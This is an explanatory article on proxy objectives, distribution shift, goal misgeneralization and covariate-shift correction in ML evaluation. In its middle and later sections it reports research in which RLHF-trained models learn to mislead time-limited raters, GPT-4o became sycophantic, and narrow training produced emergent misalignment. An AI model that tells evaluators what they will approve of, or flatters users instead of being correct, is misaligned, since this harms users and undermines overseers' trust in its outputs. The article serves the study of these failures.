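# Proxy objectives under distribution shift, and who chooses the test distribution

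## Targets, proxies and the distributions they are judged on

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that the developers of a machine-learning system use in place of the target, which is what they actually want from the system. A company that wants its support assistant to give correct answers can seldom check every answer, so it asks people to rate them and trains the assistant to earn high ratings. Correctness is the target and the rating is the proxy. Developers also use a proxy when they test a system, because a score on a fixed set of questions stands in for usefulness at work. They rely on proxies because proxies take less effort to measure than targets and are often good. For example, most answers that a careful reader approves are correct.

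How often a proxy agrees with its target depends on the cases used to compare them. A distribution describes which cases occur and how often. A system learns from cases in the training distribution, evaluators score it on cases from the test distribution, and users bring it cases from the deployment distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in training or testing and the cases in use. The mix of inputs, the frequency of each class, or the right answer to the same input may change, and each kind of change needs its own treatment.

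Many of the results that developers publish come from benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as test data combined with a performance metric, which researchers take to represent some task and use to compare models. Someone has to choose both the metric, which is usually a proxy, and the data, which fixes the test distribution.

### An invented support assistant

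Suppose a software company trains an assistant to answer customers' questions, using approval by human raters as the reward. Raters can check the answers to easy questions, such as how to reset a password. They don't have time to check the answers to hard ones, such as why two products corrupt each other's files under one setting, so they approve any that read well.

Among approved answers to easy questions, 2% are wrong. Among approved answers to hard questions, 40% are wrong. Suppose also that raters approve the same share of answers to both kinds, so that the mix of approved answers matches the mix of questions. If *h* is the share of hard questions, the overall error among approved answers is

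(1 − *h*) × 2% + *h* × 40%.

When 5% of the questions are hard, the easy ones contribute 1.9 percentage points of error and the hard ones 2.0, for an overall error rate of 3.9%. When 50% are hard, the contributions are 1 and 20 points, and the error rate is 21%. The assistant has not been retrained and is no worse at any individual question. The approval rate is also the same, so a manager who watches only approval would see no difference between the two cases.

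If the company can tolerate an error rate of 5%, the assistant is acceptable as long as hard questions make up less than about 8% of the total. To find that limit, the company needs the error rate for each kind of question and the share of each kind in use. It can't calculate the limit from the approval rate or the 3.9% figure.

### Why a test score is an average

The arithmetic is a small case of something general. To score a model, an evaluator computes an error for each test case and averages the results. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call this average the empirical error. For a model *f* and a test set of *n* cases, each with an input *x* and a correct answer *y*, it is

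$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. In the simplest version ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. What people usually want to know is the expected error, the average over all the cases that the same source could produce:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X), Y)].$$

The subscript denotes the distribution. A model's expected error is defined only over a particular population of cases, and it generally changes when the population does.

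The standard way to estimate a model's expected performance is to test it on data held out of training. Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions under which the held-out score is a sound estimate. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The cases must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them for the average score to be stable. These conditions are sufficient, but weaker versions are sometimes enough.

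The resulting guarantee covers new cases from the same source as the test cases. It covers deployment only if deployment cases also come from that source. If they don't, a larger test does not help. Suppose experts with unlimited time check 1,000 of the assistant's approved answers, of which 5% are to hard questions. They would find an error rate near 3.9%, with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. Checking a million answers would shrink the standard error to about 0.02 points, but the estimate would still be 17 points too low for a help desk where half the questions are hard.

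Even generalizing from a test set to similar questions requires care. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test's questions are only a sample of that population. In an analysis of 22 language models, NIST found that some pairs could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The test's makers still define that wider population, and it may not include the queries a help desk receives.

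Small differences between test sets can change a model's score, as happened in image recognition. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the field's main benchmark for years. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, Recht and colleagues rebuilt its test set in 2019, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could, and established models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new one. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of images were assembled. Years of tuning to the old test would not explain why the gap was smaller for newer and more accurate models.

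The order of the models hardly changed. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* generalises this finding: rankings carry over from one dataset to another surprisingly well, while accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets. This is useful to someone choosing between two models, but much less useful to someone who needs the error to stay under 5%. Researchers have observed this pattern, but no theorem guarantees it, and rankings can reverse. A rival support assistant that is wrong on 4% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones would have a higher overall error rate than the first assistant if 5% of questions were hard (4.3% against 3.9%), but a much lower one if 50% were hard (7% against 21%).

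### Three ways a good score can mislead

A system can score well on the proxy its evaluators measure and badly on the target they care about, even when the test cases match deployment perfectly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common method of training a model on people's judgements of its output. The study distinguished whether an answer was correct, whether a person with limited time thought it correct, and the reward used in training, which was an automatic imitation of human judgement. The reward was therefore a proxy for human judgement, which was itself a proxy for correctness.

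Their evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. Training raised approval by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two question-answering set-ups and by 14.3 points in programming, while correctness barely changed. In one of the question-answering set-ups, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. (The invented 40% above is a different measure, the share of accepted answers that are wrong.) The models had seven billion parameters and are far weaker than current ones, so the exact figures are mostly of historical interest, but the habits of raters may be more durable. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended over three rounds to favour dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible.

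**The test cases differ from deployment.** Even a perfect metric, with the correct answer to every test question established by experts, would give a misleading score if users asked different questions. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics benchmark with too much algebra, which is easy, and too little combinatorics and number theory. The model behaves the same way on any given problem in the benchmark and in deployment, but the benchmark overstates its overall accuracy.

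The pattern appears in products like the one in the invented example. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) reports a contest in which seven systems answered questions about the European Union's AI Act. Answers tended to be less correct on questions the annotator rated as more difficult, with a moderate correlation. On the 18 questions rated hard, the failure rate was 12.62% by a loose count and 30.79% by a strict one. The same systems would probably have scored lower in a contest with more of those questions.

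**Someone with a stake in the result may choose the test cases.** A vendor of the support assistant could test it on a set with 5% hard questions and truthfully report 3.9%. Another mix, just as easy to justify, would have given 21%. The vendor may not even intend to flatter the product, since people tend to test a system on the uses they had in mind while building it. But a good score matters commercially. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to obtain a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. When a score matters this much, readers have reason to ask what other tests the developer ran and did not report.

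These problems need different remedies, and it is easy to apply the wrong one. Sampling real customer questions corrects the mix of questions, but not the errors of raters who cannot recognise a wrong answer. Expert grading corrects those errors without changing the mix. With an outside evaluator, the developer no longer chooses the cases, but the evaluator can still pick unrepresentative ones or grade them by a poor proxy.

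On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Offline tests "generally looked good" and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but none of the deployment tests tracked sycophancy.

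That trial drew its cases from deployment itself, so an unrepresentative set of questions is unlikely to explain the good result. But it measured whether users liked the answers, much as the new reward had. The offline tests, which OpenAI had chosen itself, had a different weakness. They lacked cases in which an answer could please users without serving them. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it picked the tests to make the model look good. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because the test results were good, and later called that the wrong decision.

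### Deciding whether a result supports a use

Anyone who relies on a reported result has to decide whether it supports a particular use, which is a narrower question than whether the test is good. Freiesleben and Zezulka, borrowing from the theory of psychological testing, treat validity as a property of how people interpret or use a score, so the same score can be valid evidence for one conclusion and worthless for another.

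The path from a test score to a decision has several steps. A score on a test set may support a claim about new cases from the same source. With evidence from other datasets and metrics, it may support a claim about related tests. With an argument that the test captures the essentials of the task, it may support a claim about the task as a whole. Acting on the result also requires a rule for turning scores into decisions that reflects the real benefits and drawbacks of those decisions, treats subgroups fairly and avoids harmful wider effects. A gap at any step can invalidate the conclusion, even if the other steps are sound.

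For the support assistant, 3.9% is decent evidence for a company whose customers mostly write in about forgotten passwords, but poor evidence for one that serves systems administrators, who search the manual first and write in only when they can't find the answer there. A buyer can't tell which case applies from the percentage alone and needs to know what the test covered. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that authors state the intended interpretation of a score, the population it refers to, how they ran the test and what decision it should inform.

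### What each party knows

The developer knows the most about the system, including what reward it used in training, which tests it ran and which results it left out, but it knows less about how people use the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a few general-purpose models are now the basis for applications in health care, finance, education and other fields, which makes it hard for developers and regulators to follow the full range of uses and very difficult to test for all of them before release.

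An independent evaluator controls its own test and has less reason to overstate the system's performance, but it also has less access. Leading companies have internal models more capable than their public ones, and outsiders often lack the training data information, money and computing power to replicate the companies' work.

Users, including businesses that build a model into their own services, know the deployment distribution best because they generate it. But they may struggle to notice errors, since people tend to ask about things they cannot easily check.

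Regulators increasingly depend on the results. Eriksson and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act uses benchmarks to help show that high-risk systems are accurate and robust, and to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Yet policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and companies along the supply chain share little with one another. In the support assistant example, a vendor that tested carefully would have the 2% and the 40%, and the customer would know from its logs that half the questions are hard, but neither could calculate the 21% without the other's figures.

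## Why a learned proxy follows its target on some inputs and not on others

The invented support assistant gave convincing wrong answers because its raters approved them. A perfectly accurate reward would not rule out a similar failure. Suppose the company hires experts who grade every training answer correctly. The product manual gives the correct answer to 99% of the training questions and is out of date for the other 1%. An assistant that always works out the correct answer scores 100% in training, while one that repeats the manual scores 99%.

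Training pushes a system towards higher scores but in practice stops short of perfection, so a gain of one percentage point creates little pressure to produce an assistant that looks beyond the manual. The company then sells the product to systems administrators, who write in when the manual hasn't solved their problem. If the manual is wrong for half of their questions, the assistant that repeats it would score 50%, while one that looks beyond it would still score 100%.

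The questions on which the manual is out of date are distinguishing cases, where pursuing the proxy and pursuing the target lead to different behaviour. The system learned "repeat the manual" as a proxy because it fitted nearly all of the training cases, although nobody at the company chose it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this goal misgeneralization, and uses "goal misspecification" for failures that begin with an imperfect reward, such as the approval of hurried raters.

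### From shortcuts to misdirected goals

Researchers first described the pattern in classifiers. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. To illustrate, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position rather than shape, so it did very well on new pictures arranged the same way but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

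At least three rules fit those training pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give the right answers on a held-out test from the same source, so that test cannot show which one the model learned. The same problem occurs with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there to make its prediction.

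A system that acts can use real skill in pursuit of the wrong goal, whereas a classifier with a shortcut only makes wrong predictions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations. Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by rewarding what it does. In the paper's version of the video game CoinRun, the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

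CoinRun generates a new layout for every level, so the agent trained on varied levels, but the coin was always at the end. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more reliably.

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for the failure. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that carry over to new situations, and a proxy must track the target in training but diverge from it elsewhere. Most real tasks meet both conditions. Whether the agent then learns the proxy depends largely on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Proxies have an advantage because they often rely on simpler features or bring more frequent rewards.

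Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea to any learning system. Their definition requires that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting but behave in a way that fits some other goal, which excludes systems that simply break. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed the bot, kept collecting penalties and did worse than an agent that did nothing.

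Another of their examples shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the training data distinguishes it from the right one. An agent in a simple grid was rewarded for collecting apples and could pick up shields for protection against monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth having. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training had rewarded it for apples but never for shields themselves, so the data did distinguish the two goals. But overvaluing shields reduced its reward too little over 25 steps for training to correct the error. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and did not make the mistake.

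### Distinguishing levels and two theorems

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, gave such examples a common mathematical form. Their unit is the level, one complete situation such as a particular maze. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let *V*(π; θ) be the average return, or total reward, that policy π earns on the target in level θ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Later rewards count for less, so the best policies are quick. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best achievable return:

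$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the target. It is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy gets a return on the target that is more than *C* below the best possible. For example, suppose a mouse in a maze has the target "reach the cheese" and the proxy "go to the top left corner". If the cheese is in that corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse can usually satisfy the proxy by going to the corner and staying there, without ever reaching the cheese.

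In a *proxy-distinguishing shift*, the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in the training distribution to β in the deployment distribution. All other levels in both distributions are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

Standard training searches for the policy with the highest average return over the training distribution. It seldom finds that exact policy, so the theory treats any policy whose average return is within a small tolerance ε of the highest as acceptable. By Theorem 1, if α is no larger than ε, at least one acceptable policy is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls short of the best deployment return on the target by more than β*C*.

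The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy everywhere, which costs it nothing on non-distinguishing levels. On distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, the whole return, and those levels make up only a share α of training. If π\* is a policy that is optimal for the target in every level, then

$$V(\pi;\text{train}) \ge V(\pi^*;\text{train}) - \alpha \ge V(\pi^*;\text{train}) - \varepsilon.$$

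In deployment, the policy loses more than *C* on a share β of levels. If α and ε are both 1%, β is 90% and *C* is 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 in deployment.

To minimize worst-case regret, minimax regret training replaces the fixed training distribution with an adversary that looks for levels where the current policy has the most regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese out of the corner, so levels that were rare in training become common. By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever the values of α and β.

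The theory assumes that a policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy acts optimally in every level and has no regret. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a near-minimax-regret policy has a worst-case regret of at most ε. Its regret under the deployment distribution can be no higher, because the adversary could have chosen that distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse: any policy that stays within ε of the best under every possible shift must be a near-minimax-regret policy.

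An adversary that looked only for low returns could fill training with mazes in which nobody can reach the cheese, so every policy scores zero and there is nothing to learn. A regret-seeking adversary has no reason to choose these mazes, because regret in them is also zero.

The guarantee weakens when the system can't observe everything that matters. Two levels may look identical but require different actions, so no policy is optimal in both and some regret is unavoidable. The bound then grows from ε to ε plus a gap, the amount by which unavoidable regret in the adversary's worst case exceeds unavoidable regret in deployment. A support assistant that can't inspect the customer's computer is in this position, and if the gap is large, the bound on its regret is weak.

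### Tests in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three families of small mazes and varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison. Their standard training method was domain randomization, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. They tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

| Grid world | Target | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels that standard training needed |
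|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

With fewer distinguishing levels than this, the agents still earned high returns on non-distinguishing levels, but on distinguishing levels they scored well on the proxy instead. They could still navigate the mazes but did not seek the cheese. The thresholds apply only to these mazes and training runs. In CoinRun 2% had been enough, and longer training made standard agents slightly more robust in Cheese on a Dish, so no percentage can be assumed safe for another task.

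The team compared domain randomization with two regret-based methods. Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) samples levels from the same training distribution, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL does this too, and also makes small random edits to the stored levels. Both methods need an estimate of the best return possible in a level, and the practical estimate was the highest return the agent had achieved there. For comparison, the team also computed the exact maximum with an algorithm that solves the maze, which is rarely possible outside toy problems.

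In most conditions the adversary found the rare levels and replayed them far more often than chance. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based combination learned the target when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some learned it with fewer. ACCEL with the exact maximum succeeded in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000.

The other combinations failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough. An adversary that replays levels must first encounter a distinguishing one, which seldom happens when α is tiny and never happens when it is zero. ACCEL's edits did not help in the main experiments because the researchers allowed only edits that preserved a level's class. In a further experiment, they allowed edits that could change the class, such as moving the cheese out of the corner, and ACCEL could then prevent the failure even with α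 at zero.

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical regret estimate did worse than domain randomization. Training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense, while distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, the agent was unlikely to reach a high return by luck, so its best past result was lower than what was possible and the estimate of its regret was too low. The adversary therefore passed over the levels the agent most needed. The bad estimates hurt ACCEL's performance more than PLR's, apparently because ACCEL had more freedom to alter levels.

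### Which goal a system learns

Theorem 1 shows that standard training may return a policy that pursues the proxy. It doesn't give the probability of this outcome, which depends on inductive bias, a factor the theorem leaves out. The failure was common in the mazes, but an agent with a different inductive bias might have learned to pursue the cheese.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied those tendencies directly. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, some in one stage and most in two stages with different goals. Then they offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. Training had not specified which object to choose in these pairs, but a single score for each object predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered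 more than colour. Goals from the first stage persisted after the second, and when the two goals shared a feature, agents put much less value on the new feature.

Swapping the order of the training stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably, even though the goals were the same. Brown and Young could also predict an agent's preferences from its training history with a simple model. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to anticipate the failure, but the particular biases may not hold in other environments. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that learned to seek a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it took the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape.

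### When the reward is wrong on the rare cases

Theorem 2 assumes that the space of levels includes those that distinguish the proxy from the target, and that the reward is correct on them. Both assumptions are easy to satisfy in a maze. Hurried raters break the second because they grade badly on the hard questions that would separate a correct answer from a convincing one. An adversary searching for more of these questions would be using a faulty measure of regret, and training on them would reward convincing wrong answers more often.

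*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of this worry. It considers a system that answers questions and earns reward when an evaluator believes the answer. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every system that is optimal under all conditions will give the answer the evaluator would believe, regardless of what the system itself believes. The result concerns ideal systems, but the evaluators Wen and colleagues studied did make errors that a model could exploit.

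The risk remains even when every training label is correct. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes. "Predict whether the code works" and "predict what the engineer would say" then fit the training data equally well, and they differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if training doesn't favor one equally capable system over another, it may produce one that imitates the engineer. Like Theorem 1, this result shows only that the outcome is possible. It would not apply to a training method that somehow favored honest answers, but the reward alone does not favor them.

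### Language models

The assumption about the space of levels is harder to meet for language models, because nobody can enumerate the conversations a chatbot will have the way a program can generate every arrangement of a small maze. The basic mechanism still appears in language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknowns and then worked out a sum. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" Every example had included a question, so asking one looked like part of the task.

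More recent experiments have produced the failure through training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on mathematics problems in which the user always proposed the correct solution and the model agreed. Because agreeing was always correct in training, the model learned to endorse wrong solutions too. They trained another model to score restaurant reviews, and every training review that mentioned ambience was favourable. The model's accuracy fell when they reversed this connection in the test data.

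Their remedy was to ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, such as giving higher scores to reviews that mention ambience, and to leave that instruction out after training. The best such instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces how much training changes the model as a whole. In the mathematics experiment, however, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the method much less effective. Developers also have to know which proxy to name, because instructions that named the wrong feature of the reviews worked much worse.

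These models had between two and eight billion parameters, and a larger model might not use the same shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), which offers some evidence from larger models, found that language models rely on accidental links between sentence structure and subject matter, and that a user can exploit those links to get around a model's refusals. It did not cover reasoning models, and its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are tentative because the researchers could not confirm what those models had been trained on.

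Training on a narrow subject can also change a model's behaviour far outside that subject. Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers on unrelated topics, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains this as shortcut learning. Every example combined writing insecure code with the manner of someone hiding malicious intent, so nothing in the data separated the two. When Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but presented it as teaching material, the broad misalignment did not appear.

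How far such behaviour spreads may be fairly predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that, across models and training settings, the spread to other domains closely tracks how well the model has learned the behaviour in its original domain (*R*² = 0.97). Changing ordinary training settings generally could not reduce the spread without also reducing what the model learned. However, training only the last three layers produced less spread than training only the first three, for the same amount of learning. According to *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), behaviour also spreads less when the model learns it under instructions that take it further from its default character. This work begins to supply the likelihoods that Theorem 1 omits, though more for habits and tone than for goals pursued over long tasks.

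Tools for monitoring models can also learn a proxy instead of their target. One such tool is a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect a behaviour such as deception. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a good score on data like the training data cannot show whether a probe has learned to detect the behaviour or only something that accompanies it.

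### When training can separate the two

Sometimes a developer can remove an unwanted feature without knowing what it is. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues train a model once, find the strongest single direction of change in its weights, and then retrain it from the start while blocking change in that direction. On the insecure-code data, this eliminated the misaligned answers, and the second model did 98% as well on the task as the first. On a set of bad medical advice, it cut misalignment about fivefold. Their proof requires that the unwanted feature be much the same in every example, that the task be varied, and that the pairing of the two be unlikely under the original model. A proxy that seems natural, such as trusting the manual, might not meet the last condition.

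Another approach compares data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and keeps the features whose relation to the answer is stable. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, analyse when this can work. They use γ for how much the environments differ in their effect on the spurious features. If γ is zero, it can be impossible to identify the stable features even with unlimited data. If γ is positive and the differences between environments cover enough directions, the number of examples needed per environment follows, in one version of their model,

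$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where *d* is the number of dimensions in the data, *k* the number that are stable and |ℰ| the number of environments. Halving γ quadruples the data required, whereas halving the number of environments only doubles it. A few hospitals with different equipment and patients can therefore be worth more than many similar ones. This formula comes from a simplified linear model. Zhou and colleagues also construct cases in which the data suffice in principle but, under a standard kind of assumption about computational hardness, no practical algorithm can find the stable features. Those are worst cases, and ordinary data may be easier.

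Adding distinguishing cases can also lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained two image-and-text models on increasing numbers of spurious correlations. The models became more accurate on kinds of spurious correlation they had not seen, but less accurate on ordinary images, perhaps because the shortcuts had been helping there. A developer who tested only on ordinary images would have seen only the drop in accuracy and might well have kept the original model.

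## Correcting a result when the mix of inputs changes (covariate shift)

The support assistant's error rate rose from 3.9% to 21% only because customers asked more hard questions. If evaluators know what users ask, they can often correct a test score for this kind of change without grading any answers from deployment.

Statisticians call the change covariate shift, "covariate" being their word for an input. Shimodaira defined it in 2000 for models that learn from one distribution and make predictions on another. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, set out the definition, which applies equally well to testing a finished system:

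$$p_{\text{test}}(x) \neq p_{\text{deploy}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid x).$$

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs *x* differs between the test and deployment, but the correct answer *y* to any given input does not. If class frequencies change instead (label shift), or the correct answers do (concept shift), evaluators need other methods. The correction also fails if the company changes the system after testing it. Truong and Koyejo point out that an update or a new prompt template can alter a model's responses to the same items, and reweighting the old results cannot correct for that.

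### Weighting each test case

Let *L*(*x*) be the system's expected error on input *x*. Under covariate shift it is the same in the test and in deployment, so

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\text{deploy}}[\ell] &= \sum_x p_{\text{deploy}}(x)\,L(x) = \sum_x p_{\text{test}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{deploy}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\,L(x) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[w(x)\,\ell], \qquad \text{where } w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{deploy}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}.
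\end{aligned}$$

The first line multiplies and divides by the test frequency. The second is an average over test cases that weights each error by *w*(*x*). This importance weight is the case's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the test. In practice, evaluators usually divide the sum of the weighted errors by the sum of the weights, which Truong and Koyejo recommend as more stable than dividing by the number of cases.

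Suppose experts have graded 1,000 of the assistant's answers, 950 to easy questions and 50 to hard ones, and half the questions in deployment are hard. Each answer to an easy question gets a weight of 50%/95%, or about 0.53, and each answer to a hard one gets 50%/5%, or 10. The experts found 19 wrong answers to easy questions and 20 to hard ones. After weighting, the easy errors count as 10 and the hard errors as 200. The weights of all 1,000 answers add up to 1,000, so the corrected error rate is 210/1,000, or 21%.

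The derivation divides by the test frequency, so every input that occurs in deployment must have some chance of appearing in the test (the support condition). If the two distributions share no inputs, the test provides no information about deployment, even to an evaluator who knows both distributions exactly.

### Estimating the weights

The company rarely knows the two frequencies, but it can estimate their ratio from a log of customers' questions. Nobody has to answer or grade the logged questions. A common method is to pool them with the test questions and train a classifier to tell which source each one came from. If *c*(*x*) is the classifier's probability that *x* came from deployment, the weight is

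$$w(x) = \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{deploy}}} \cdot \frac{c(x)}{1 - c(x)}.$$

With 1,000 questions from each source, the pool contains 550 hard questions, 500 of them from the log. A good classifier therefore gives a hard question a 91% probability of coming from deployment, and the weight is 500/50, or 10. For an easy question, the probability is 500/1,450, or 34%, and the weight is 500/950, or 0.53. With real questions, the classifier would use features such as wording, product and length, because nobody has labelled the logged questions as easy or hard.

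Other methods choose weights that make the test inputs resemble the deployment inputs, for example by matching their averages. Kimura and Hino caution that matching a limited number of averages may not recover the true ratio however much data there is, and that estimates get much worse when the two distributions are far apart.

The classifier method was popular for years before anyone proved how accurate its final estimate would be. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, gave the first such guarantee for logistic regression, a standard classifier. It covers any bounded measure of error, however irregularly the errors are scattered among the inputs. In exchange, both distributions must belong to the same exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian and Poisson distributions. The number of samples needed is then at most proportional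 to

$$\frac{B^4 D}{\varepsilon^8},$$

where ε is the error allowed in the estimate, *D* is the number of parameters that describe the family, and *B* limits how far apart the two distributions are. Halving ε multiplies this number by 256, so the formula is of little use for planning a test. It does show that the required data grow at a polynomial rate, where they might have grown exponentially.

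Their algorithm discards test cases whose estimated weights exceed a threshold. If cases with very large weights make up at most a share ε of deployment, ignoring them changes the estimate by only about ε. Under the same condition, Adil and Błasiok show that evaluators can also estimate the two distributions separately and divide one by the other. Many researchers had thought this unsound because a small error in the denominator can cause a huge error in the ratio. Discarding the largest ratios limits this error, although the evaluator has to estimate the denominator more accurately than the numerator.

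### How precise the corrected figure is

Weighting makes an estimate less precise because a few cases end up counting for a lot. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

the number of unweighted cases that would give roughly the same precision. The assistant's weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 5,263, so the 1,000 graded answers are worth about 190. A milder shift costs much less. Truong and Koyejo's algebra-heavy mathematics benchmark, for example, is 60% algebra, 20% geometry and 20% combinatorics, while the three are equally common in deployment. The weights are 5/9 for algebra and 5/3 for the others, and the effective sample size is still 77% of the actual one.

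Effective sample size is only a rough guide because it does not account for where the errors are. A sample of 190 unweighted cases would give a standard error of 3.0 percentage points. The assistant's actual standard error is about 3.5 points, because the heavily weighted questions are also the ones whose outcomes vary most. The 95% interval is wide, from about 14% to 28%, but even its lower end is too high for a company that can tolerate only 5%.

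Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, derive a floor for the standard error of estimates that use the full weights. Take any group of cases that makes up a share α of deployment and a share β of the test, and let σ be the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for any input in the group. The standard error is then at least

$$\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}.$$

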